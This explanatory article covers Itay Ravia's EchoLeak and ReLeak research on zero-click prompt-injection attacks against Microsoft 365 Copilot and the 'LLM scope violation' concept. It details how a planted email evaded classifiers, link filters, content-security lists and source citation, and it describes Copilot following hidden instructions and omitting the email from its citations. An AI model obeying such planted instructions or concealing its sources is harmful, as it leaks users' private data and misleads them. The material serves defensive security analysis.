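# Itay Ravia on LLM scope violations and the security of AI agents

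## Itay Ravia and how AI assistants come to read an attacker's text

Itay Ravia, a security researcher, heads Cato AI Labs, a team at the network-security company Cato Networks that looks for flaws in artificial intelligence (AI) products. His best-known work concerns EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, that let an outsider extract a company's private data by sending one email. Ravia (2025) described the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* and named its central technique "LLM scope violation" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). His team later found flaws in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and its findings are relevant to a wider dispute over whether such agents are insecure by design.

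### Career and employer

The public account of Ravia's career comes from a short biography by his employer, Cato Networks. It describes him as a graduate of Talpiot, the Israeli military's programme for recruits with exceptional ability in science, and a former director of research in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. It also lists the Israel Defense Award, but gives no dates and does not name the work behind the award. It mentions talks on conventional software flaws, AI in the life sciences and AI agents.

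Ravia came to Cato Networks when it bought Aim Security, an Israeli company founded in 2022. His team began as Aim's research department, Aim Labs. Cato Networks (2025) announced the purchase, its first acquisition, on 3 September 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025), Cato did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at $350 million. The team became Cato AI Labs but otherwise changed little. Aim Security's *Zero BS AI Security Research* and Cato Networks' *Cato AI Labs* are versions of the same web page, and both trace the group's origin to frustration with "theoretical AI security research". Cato has a separate research group, Cato CTRL, which also has prompt-injection findings. Cato Networks (2026) credits that group, not Ravia's, with HashJack, a technique that targets AI assistants in web browsers.

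Aim sold protection to companies that wanted to use AI without losing control of their data. Its software monitored what employees typed into public chatbots and coding assistants. Its AI Firewall enforced customers' policies on traffic between users, AI agents and the customers' own AI applications, and a scanning tool checked models and agents for weaknesses before they went into service. Cato has since built a product line, Cato AI Security, on this technology. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks rolls out Neural Edge and AI Security* (2026) reported that the line launched in March 2026.

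In the purchase announcement, Cato presented the research team as the foundation of Aim's products and cited EchoLeak as its recent achievement. Ravia's own EchoLeak report ends by recommending an Aim product. This commercial interest does not make the technical findings doubtful. The programmer and writer Simon Willison noted on the day of the disclosure that Microsoft had already rolled out a fix (Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*), which is evidence that the flaw was real. The commercial interest is a stronger reason for caution about broader claims, especially that existing defences fail and customers need a new kind.

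### How a retrieval assistant answers a question

Suppose an employee opens Copilot in Word and asks how parental leave works at her company. The language model behind Copilot was trained on general text that did not include her employer's leave policy, so Copilot runs a search before passing her question to the model.

Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot uses the question to query Microsoft Graph, the service through which Microsoft's programs reach an organisation's data. The search can cover her mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. If it returns a page of the staff handbook, an email from her manager and a chat message from last spring, Copilot adds text from all three to her question and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Everything the model receives at this point is its context, which it uses to write an answer. According to Microsoft's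 training material, Copilot then runs further checks on the answer for security, privacy and compliance before showing it in Word.

This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a name that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020). A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes those facts hard to update or trace to a source. To address this, Lewis and Perez gave the model a second memory, outside its parameters, where it could look things up. The combination beat models without such a memory on three question-answering tasks and produced more specific and more factual text.

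Two features of the search matter for an attacker, and the first is how it picks documents. A common method converts every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages closest to it. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ravia assumed a search of this type when he explained EchoLeak, though he noted that the details of Copilot's search engine are not public. This kind of measure captures a passage's subject but not who wrote it or whether anyone should trust it, so a stranger's email headed "guide to parental leave" can match the question as well as the handbook does.

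The other feature is the permission check. Microsoft stresses that Copilot reads only what the signed-in user is allowed to read. This stops an employee from using Copilot to read a colleague's salary file, but it doesn't protect against incoming mail, because she is allowed to read her own inbox and anyone who has her address can put text there.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question, the handbook page and any stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts which token comes next. It processes a sentence that gives an order the same way whether the sentence came from the developer or from the email.

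Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance and leaving slots for the user's input, so the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark untrusted passages as data and train a model to prioritise its proper instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but the model does not inherently separate instructions from data, so he thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

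His example is a recruiter's assistant that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in her CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve her for interview. She has no access to the recruiter's system, but it will read her CV, and if the attack works, she controls part of the recruiter's screening. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will process, instead of typing them to the model.

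The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In most early attacks, users typed prompts to get around a chatbot's restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker is someone else. They argued that fetching outside text and feeding it to a model comes close to running a stranger's code. They tested this on Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built around GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open through a sidebar in the Edge browser. The researchers found that instructions on the page influenced the chatbot even when they were invisible to the user. In one demonstration, which Willison highlighted in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (2023), a planted instruction made the chatbot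 coax personal information out of the user and send it to the attacker.

Greshake and colleagues also listed emails to personal assistants and AI-equipped mail programs as a way to deliver an injection. They described an assistant that reads a hostile email, looks up personal data and mails it out, with no human involved. They foresaw worms too, in which an infected assistant sends the malicious text on to other people. Much of this was a forecast about products then just arriving, and they gave demonstrations but did not measure success rates. Still, EchoLeak's class of attack was public more than two years before EchoLeak itself. Ravia's report classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection, and claims only that the technique was new and that it was the first to work on a major product without any special action by the victim.

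### Agents, guardrails and severity scores

What an injection can do depends on what the model can access. A chatbot with no connections to other systems can only mislead its user. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output causes actions such as reading mail, editing files or running commands. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to outside services such as Slack or GitHub. David C advises designers to picture the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, and to treat that as the possible harm from a successful injection.

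A zero-click attack needs no mistake or special action by the victim. In some attacks on phones, the victim does nothing at all. With an assistant like Copilot, the victim may never open the hostile email, but she still has to ask a question that causes the assistant's search to fetch it. The usual aim of such an attack is exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls.

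A guardrail is a filter or monitor around a model that tries to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Aim sold guardrails, and Cato sells them now. David C advises buyers to be wary of products that promise to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer sellers who can explain how much their products reduce it.

A CVE is a security flaw's number in a public catalogue (EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711). CVSS is a scoring system that rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

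### The Black Hat talk on model files

Ravia has also worked on a way to attack AI users without a prompt. On 6 August 2025 he spoke about malicious code inside downloadable AI models at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Data scientists often start from a model that someone else has trained and posted online. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, listed more than 1.8 million at the time, according to Coplan (2025), in *Goodbye False Sense of Model Development Security*, a marketing article for Aim. Anyone can upload one. Besides the model's numbers, many file formats contain instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and those instructions can call ordinary program functions. An attacker can use these calls to run commands on the computer that loads the file.

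Hugging Face and several security companies scan model files for this. In *Protections from model supply chain attacks are inherently flawed*, the written version of the talk, Ravia (2025) called most of these tools static scanners because they read a file without running it. They compare the functions the file would call with a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. His main objection is that a complete denylist would require someone to examine millions of functions and work out what harm each could do, while an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the list omits. Python, the language of most AI software, has thousands of add-on packages with thousands of functions in each. To test this, his team built an AI agent to search widely used packages for dangerous functions that the scanners had overlooked, and it quickly found dozens.

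David C similarly argues against filters that block known phrases in prompts, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. Lists fail in both settings because the attacker acts after the list is written and has very many options.

Ravia also argued that a static scanner cannot accurately judge files that carry their own code instead of calling functions from elsewhere, because static code analysis is "NP-hard" as a generalisation of the halting problem. This is a slip that understates his case, because the halting problem is undecidable, which is a much stronger limit. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method, but many of them can be solved given enough time. The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer it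 correctly for every program, however long the procedure runs.

The limit also applies to malicious code. If a damaging command is added to the end of any harmless program, the new program does damage if and only if the harmless part finishes. A scanner that could always determine whether code does damage could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such scanner exists.

That proof rules out only a scanner that is right about every possible file. A cautious scanner can avoid the problem by rejecting whatever it cannot analyse, or by accepting only functions on an approved list. Ravia replies that some of the best models depend on unusual functions, including ones that are dangerous in other settings, so a strict approved list would shut out models that people want. This practical reply and the count of Python functions support his argument more strongly than the appeal to complexity theory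 does.

He instead proposed loading the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop a program from accessing the rest of the machine, and recording what it does there. Antivirus software changed similarly, from matching known malicious files to watching how suspicious programs behave. The approach suits model files because loading a model consists mostly of reading data from disk, so a file that starts running system commands or opening network connections stands out. The scanner can detect this without being programmed to look for the specific function the attacker used.

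Running the file does not get around Turing's result, because a recording shows only what the code did on one occasion. Ravia supported the method with worked examples in which the sandbox caught files that static scanners had passed or could not interpret, but he gave no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. Aim had applied for a patent and, according to Coplan, had added the technique to its commercial scanner before the talk. The product ran it alongside the existing static scanner.

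## How EchoLeak took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email

Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, compared the attack they found to the zero-click attacks that take over mobile phones. The attack combined a prompt injection with fairly ordinary weaknesses in web software, and it got past four defences.

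### An email written for a human reader

In the earlier example, an employee asks Copilot about parental leave. Earlier that week, an outsider sent her a long email that looks like a collection of HR guides. She has not opened it. The guides include instructions to take the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address that points to the sender's server.

Microsoft's first defence was a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, which was supposed to catch injections before they reached the model. It relied on injections looking like messages to a machine. Ravia and his colleagues got their email past it by phrasing every instruction as a request to the recipient and never mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI. Office workers often email each other requests to compile or forward things, so a classifier strict enough to block this email would probably block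 a lot of legitimate mail too. Ravia also blamed a shortage of good collections of real injections to train on, since an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language.

### Matching one email to many questions

The email has no effect until Copilot's search retrieves it. Ravia assumed that the search compares embeddings. A short email on one subject would then have a single embedding, and only questions close to that subject would retrieve it. An attacker could research the victim and guess her likely questions, but Ravia expected this to work fairly rarely.

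The team instead spread the malicious text over as many subjects as possible, a technique it named "RAG spraying". An attacker can do this with a batch of different emails or, as EchoLeak did, with one long email. The long email works because a retrieval system can split a long document into passages and give each passage its own embedding.

In a side experiment, the team tested a more technical way to spread the passages out. They suspected that small random changes to a text, such as extra characters or a symbol in place of a letter, would move its embedding a long way but leave the text understandable to a language model. On OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002, they found that the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall as low as 0.7. On the same model, the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher than 0.7,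 so an altered copy could be further from its original than two unrelated subjects are from each other. Ravia reported only the lowest similarity, without an average or the number of trials.

The team could not use the trick against Copilot because they didn't know its embedding model, so they could not work out which alterations would cover the gaps between passages. In the simpler final attack, each passage opened with a heading that labeled it a complete guide to a common personnel subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and the same instructions followed each heading. A passage headed as a guide to leave resembles most questions about leave, so the search can fetch it along with the real handbook even if the handbook is a better match.

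In the team's demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gave no success rate, so it is hard to say how well the method would have worked in a mailbox with many genuine messages about the same subjects.

### From Copilot's answer to the attacker's server

Once the search fetches a passage of the email, the model's context contains that passage, the handbook page and the employee's question. The model answers the question and also carries out the attacker's instructions. The attacker does not need to know what secrets the company has, because the model selects what looks most sensitive. Copilot's skill at following complicated, loosely written instructions makes it useful for office work. Ravia wrote that Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and that this skill was critical to the attack.

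The attacker could take only what was in the context: the documents Copilot had fetched, the earlier messages in the chat, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and her employer. A long conversation about a planned acquisition could therefore expose much more than a single question about leave. Goldman describes Copilot as "digging into internal files" on the attacker's behalf, which suggests a wider search than the one Ravia described.

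The data still had to leave the company. Copilot could not email it to the attacker, but its answer appears in the employee's browser, which routinely contacts outside servers. If the answer contains a web address with the stolen data written into it, and the browser requests that address, the attacker can read the data in the server's log.

Microsoft's second defence was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat page converts into formatted text. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter missed some less common forms that the page still turned into working links. The team used this gap in its first complete attack, which required the victim to click a link.

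They removed the need for a click by using an image instead of a link. The filter had the same gap for images, and a browser loads an image as soon as it appears on the page.

The third defence then stopped the browser from loading it. A website can give the browser a list of servers from which it may load images, as part of a content security policy. Microsoft's list had more than twenty entries, most of them its own services, and the attacker's server was not among them. The list was safe only if no permitted server could pass requests on to an outside one. Ravia searched the permitted services and found that SharePoint would fetch a page from any address written into the request, but only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Microsoft Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the list allowed, and Teams contacted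 the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

The fourth defence was that Copilot cites its sources. An employee who saw a stranger's email cited under an answer about parental leave might become suspicious. This defence depended on the model citing everything it had used, but the email contained a request, presented as a compliance matter, never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, add that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. Even if Copilot had cited the email, the citation would have come too late to prevent the theft, because the browser loads the image when the answer appears.

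### Disclosure and repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May. Gruss said the whole process took five months, which he called "on the (very) high side". He explained that the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. Aim withheld its research until Microsoft had finished.

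Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025, and Microsoft issued an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, the same day. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical. Its CVSS score was 9.3 out of 10, according to The Next Web. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have blocked the attack before the fix.

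Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected its customers, and Aim also knew of no victims. Microsoft is well placed to know, because any stolen data would have passed through its Teams servers, but outsiders must rely on its statement.

Reddy and Gujral describe two changes that Microsoft reportedly made afterwards. Copilot began to strip the less common link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and customers gained options to keep it from using outside messages in some situations. However, an assistant that ignores outside email will miss any useful information in it.

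### "Zero-click", "first" and "integrity"

Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak requires, among other conditions, that the victim use Copilot at least occasionally in her normal work. Goldman's article makes this less clear by describing Copilot as scanning email in the background, whereas SecurityWeek reports that the attack begins when the victim asks Copilot about a subject the email covers.

Security organizations differ on what counts as a zero-click attack. Checkmarx, which sells software-security tools, called EchoLeak "a true zero-click attack" because the user only asked a question. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, contrasted EchoLeak with Reprompt, a later attack on the consumer version of Copilot that works without the user typing a prompt. But Reprompt requires the victim to click a link, which EchoLeak does not.

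The label is fair if it means that the victim makes no mistake. Training staff to distrust strange links would not have helped, because the attack relied on employees asking Copilot questions, which is what the product is for. The comparison with phones is less exact, because an attacker using EchoLeak could not choose when the theft happened and could take nothing from an employee who never used Copilot.

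Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was "first" varies within his report. In the summary, he calls it "the first known zero-click AI vulnerability". Further down, he limits the claim to attacks on major AI applications that need no specific action by the user and cause concrete damage, and qualifies it with "as far as we know". In the question-and-answer section, he adds that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or severely restricted what data could leave. In the conclusion, he drops these conditions and calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use.

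Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products", in which an injection makes a system put private data into a link and the data leaves when someone clicks. His description is compatible with the narrow claim, because EchoLeak needed no click, but it is strong evidence against the broad claim. Press coverage still tended to repeat the broad claim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* opened with "In a world first". Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but they take the details of the attack from Aim's report, so their paper is not a separate confirmation. "Real-world" here means that the attack worked on a product in commercial use, although nobody is known to have been harmed by it.

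The conclusion of Ravia's report also describes "the complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity". In computer security, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data. EchoLeak copied data without changing the originals, so it compromised confidentiality rather than integrity.

Aim may have first published different wording. SecurityWeek's article on the disclosure quotes the same passage with "novel" instead of the "first" in Cato's current copy, and with a plain statement about stolen data instead of the one about integrity. Cato's copy is dated 31 May 2025, eleven days before the disclosure, so it may preserve an earlier draft.

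### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which described three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The report came from the team that Ravia heads and was written by his colleague Vitaly Simonovich. Like EchoLeak, all three attacks began with a hostile email that the victim did not need to open and an ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve it. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explained that they differed in how the data left.

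| Route out of the company | CVE number | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer, relayed by Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| A link in a document that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Code that Copilot ran in its sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

The image route was close to EchoLeak's, but it used Microsoft's search engine Bing instead of Teams. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia printed in 2025. A more recent warning came in June 2026, when the security company Varonis published an attack that could steal emails, login codes, meeting details and private files after a single click, according to Taler (2026) in *SearchLeak*. Antipov (2026) noted in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak had used a similar channel through Bing.

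The other two routes depended on things Copilot could do besides answering questions. It could create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to the company's online storage. In the second attack, it saved a file containing a link with the stolen data in it, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reported that in Cato's tests the data arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the file. A monitor that watched only the conversation would have missed the data being sent.

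Copilot could also write and run Python programs inside a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox allowed no network traffic in or out, but Cato's researchers got around the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an escape from a Copilot sandbox that a different team had already reported that August. Microsoft rated Cato's finding critical, and its CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review.

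Antipov wrote that Copilot's protections had changed since EchoLeak, but that Copilot could still treat instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task. The classifier most clearly failed again, stopping none of the three attacks. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explained that Copilot would not carry out direct orders hidden in an email but could follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Much the same trick worked in 2025. As in EchoLeak, the list of permitted image sources failed because one of Microsoft's own services passed the request on.

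The team's search method had changed more. AI agents directed by the researchers wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. If this makes such flaws easier to find, it does so for attackers too.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. The sandbox fix therefore took between four and about seven weeks, and the Bing fix, which was the slowest, took between 12 and 16 weeks. Both were faster than the EchoLeak fix, which took five months. Microsoft again made the repairs on its own servers, and Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

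Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. The evidence on the classifier supports this, although three successful attacks do not show how many attempts it blocked. Microsoft closed the three routes by which data left. A similarly worded email might still influence what Copilot does, and the harm would then depend on what other routes remain.

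## What Ravia means by an LLM scope violation

Ravia says an LLM scope violation occurs when an attacker's specific instructions, contained in untrusted input, make a model "attend to trusted data in the model's context without the user's explicit consent". In Copilot, this is the step where a stranger's email makes the model pick out the company's private data, before any data leaves Copilot.

### The parts of the definition

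Ravia treats input as untrusted if it comes from outside the organisation. This test is easy to apply to email but fairly rough, because an employee can paste text from a stranger's web page into an internal document, where it then looks internal.

The "specific instructions" in EchoLeak told the reader to take the most sensitive information from the document, the context or previous messages. The term "scope" applies because the instruction refers to information beyond the email that contains it, and an outside email has no obvious reason to refer to earlier messages in someone's chat. A false statement, such as a fake change of bank details, could also mislead the model, but it would not be a scope violation unless it made the model use other data.

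The term "trusted data" combines two properties, which researchers call integrity (here, how far anyone can rely on the data's source) and confidentiality. The email is untrusted because a stranger could have written anything in it, but an internal report is worth stealing because it is secret. A company's published press release is trusted but public, so a model that copied it into a link would leak nothing. The defences discussed below track the two properties separately.

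"Attend to" should also be read loosely. Language models use a mechanism called attention, through which each word in the context can affect how the model processes later ones. In that literal sense, a model that receives an outside email and an internal report together always attends to both. Ravia presumably means that the attacker's instruction makes the report affect what the model writes or does. His definition does not require the data to leave the company, so a violation can happen even if a filter then blocks every way out.

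Ravia describes the fault as a breach of the principle of least privilege. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) restates the standard form of this principle, in which each user, process or component gets only the permissions it needs for its task. Android, for example, stops one app from directly reading another's files. Ravia extends the principle to passages of text, so that an "underprivileged email" from outside should not be able to use the company's data. Text does not normally have permissions, and Copilot's permission check covered only the employee.

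### Stack overflows and borrowed privileges

Ravia justifies a new term by comparing it with "stack overflow". A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting adjacent memory. The stack is the region where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. An overflow there can replace the address the program will return to, letting an attacker choose what runs next. Engineers responded with stack canaries, secret values placed between the block and the return address. The program checks the canary before returning and stops if it has changed.

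Ravia argues that the term "buffer overflow" explained the general fault, but that the narrower term "stack overflow" was extremely important for developing the canary. He overstates the result a little when he says canaries make exploitation impossible in most circumstances, since attackers can sometimes read the secret value or overwrite something else. A larger problem with the comparison is that a canary check only tests whether a value has changed, while detecting a scope violation requires understanding what a sentence means and what the user wanted. The new term will help defenders as much as "stack overflow" did only if someone finds a similarly mechanical check.

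His other comparison is with a "suid binary", a program on Unix systems that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. An ordinary user cannot edit the system's password records but can run a password-changing program that edits them. In EchoLeak, the email was like the ordinary user and the model was like the privileged program. But the password program can check with the operating system who started it, so it can restrict each user to changing their own password. A language model has no equally reliable record of who wrote each sentence in its context.

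### Is "prompt injection" too coarse?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Ravia links EchoLeak to three entries, LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04, and says it fits best under LLM01, prompt injection. He thinks that category is too broad to guide defences. A general detector of malicious prompts missed EchoLeak's email, but a narrower one could look for instructions that refer to content outside the message containing them.

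OWASP changes its numbering between editions, and Ravia's numbers fit the *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*. In that edition, LLM02 is sensitive information disclosure and LLM04 is data and model poisoning, which includes the poisoning of embedding data. Ravia may have cited LLM04 because the email was designed to be found by an embedding search. In the *Top 10 for LLMs and Gen AI Apps 2023-24*, LLM04 was denial of service, which is unrelated to EchoLeak. He did not cite the 2025 edition's LLM05, improper output handling, although it seems a better match for the link formats that Microsoft's filter missed.

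SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), still ranks prompt injection first, as a single category. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the accompanying advice, which is to assume that attackers will eventually get their instructions followed, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. A designer can follow this advice without distinguishing types of injection, which weakens Ravia's case for finer categories.

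### A worked example

Suppose an employee at a manufacturer uses an assistant whose context contains three items.

| Item | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's question | The employee (trusted) | The employee |
| An email about an order | A customer (untrusted) | The employee and the customer |
| A production report with delivery dates and unit costs | The company (trusted) | Company staff |

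She asks the assistant to summarize the email and the report. It tells her that the customer wants to know when the order will arrive, and that the report shows a two-week delay. The answer combines trusted and untrusted text, but this is harmless because the assistant used the report at her request.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to add the unit costs to a web address on the sender's server. She asks for the same summary, and the assistant writes the link. This is a clear scope violation because an outsider's instruction made the model use internal data for a purpose she never approved.

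The case is harder to classify if she tells the assistant to do whatever the email requests without having read it to the end. She has agreed to let it act on the email, but she doesn't know that this includes revealing costs. If general permission counts as explicit consent, an attacker only needs a victim who delegates her inbox, but if she has to approve every use of internal data, delegating saves her much less work. Ravia does not say how specific consent must be.

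An honest customer might ask only when his order will arrive. The employee asks the assistant to reply, and the answer requires a date from the report. This is not a violation, because Ravia's definition requires an attacker. But software cannot observe whether the customer is honest, and the assistant does much the same thing here as in the theft. An outsider's text determines which internal information it looks up, and it sends that information to the outsider.

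Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, distinguish harmful injections from useful changes of task by where the text that caused the change came from and how far the change goes. The theft and the honest request both come from outside emails, so the distinction here depends on what the assistant reveals. Someone at the company has to decide that customers may learn delivery dates but not unit costs, and the assistant cannot reliably infer that rule from the email.

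### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The suid comparison closely resembles a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save output under that file's name. The compiler used its own permission to carry out the request and overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

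Hardy proposed that the requester supply the permission along with the file name, so that the deputy would not have to rely on its own authority. "Confused deputy" covers more kinds of harm than Ravia's term. For example, an email that makes an agent delete files exploits a confused deputy even if the agent reads no private data. But Hardy's compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names, while a language model can treat any sentence in its context as a request. Ravia's term draws attention to the way that context mixes text from different sources.

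Willison applied a different concept, the "lethal trifecta", to EchoLeak. A system has the trifecta if it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A designer can look for this combination before any attack, and removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. But the trifecta describes a whole system, so it cannot help decide whether a particular email is an attack. A scope violation is a single event, and it can happen in a system with no way to send data out.

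Willison did not consider scope violation "a new pattern, or one that particularly warrants a specific term". He is right about the pattern, which Greshake and colleagues had described in 2023. The term does add a useful detail to "prompt injection" by connecting the source of an instruction with the data it targets. But *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) had already stated that connection more precisely in May 2025, the month before Aim disclosed EchoLeak. It set out formal rules for which data may influence an agent's actions and who may receive that data. Ravia's term is more a convenient description of EchoLeak's central step than a new theory of it.

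Since then, the term seems to appear mostly in accounts of EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral adopted it in their case study, and Information Security Buzz presented it in June 2025 as "A New Class of Exploitation". The term is not among OWASP's ten categories for 2026. OWASP has a separate list for AI agents, published on 9 December 2025 according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. That list has a category called "Agent Goal Hijack", which Fidelis Security illustrates with EchoLeak.

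*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the fault in terms closer to Willison's, as untrusted text controlling a system that can both retrieve confidential data and send it anywhere. It gives ShadowLeak as a related case, in which an email contained hidden instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. This supports Ravia's expectation that other assistants would have the same weakness. Microsoft, whose product had the original flaw, uses the term "lethal trifecta" in *Information-flow control*, an article about its defences.

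### Guardrails against scope violations

Ravia's report and Aim Security's EchoLeak page both announce real-time guardrails that protect against scope violations and could work with any AI agent or retrieval assistant. Neither says how the guardrails work, what share of attacks they stop or how often they block legitimate messages. These figures matter because both sources say that existing public guardrails do not mitigate the problem.

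Ravia calls the sentence asking for the most sensitive information the "core red flag" of the attack, which suggests a filter that detects text referring to information outside its own message. Such a filter might catch EchoLeak's email. But the honest customer's question about his delivery also refers to information that only the company has, so the filter would have to rate how suspicious each request is, and attackers could reword theirs to get past it.

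*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a more general objection to using one model to guard another. The guard is also vulnerable to text designed to mislead it, and an attacker can optimise an input to get past both models at once. The paper accepts that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, but argues that a system should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security rules outside it.

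### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and checking them before the system acts. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines labels with two language models. One model sees the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The other reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but cannot give instructions to the planner. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy uses these records to allow or refuse each tool call.

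In the delivery example, the plan might be to extract the order number from the customer's email, look up the date and send a reply. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to this plan, but it could still corrupt a value, such as the address for the reply, so CaMeL checks the labels as well as separating the models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even CaMeL's restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

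FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives every item an integrity label and a confidentiality label. When an agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and only people who could read both may read the result. In the worked example, the employee and the customer may read the email, and company staff may read the report. Only the employee is in both groups:

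{employee, customer} ∩ {employee, other staff} = {employee}

FIDES can then apply two rules. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced it, and data may go only to people its label allows to read it. The second rule stops a reply containing the delivery date from going to the customer automatically, whether or not he is honest. The system can then ask the employee to approve the message, which makes Ravia's "explicit consent" a step in the process. Microsoft describes a similar case in which a curious colleague, Marco, asks about sales figures he is not yet allowed to see.

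These rules would block a lot of legitimate work in a simple agent, because one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted text in a variable that the main model can pass to a tool without reading. A separate model with no tools can read the text and summarise it. The designer can also restrict that model to a yes-or-no answer, so an attacker can do very little to influence the main model.

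### What the protection costs

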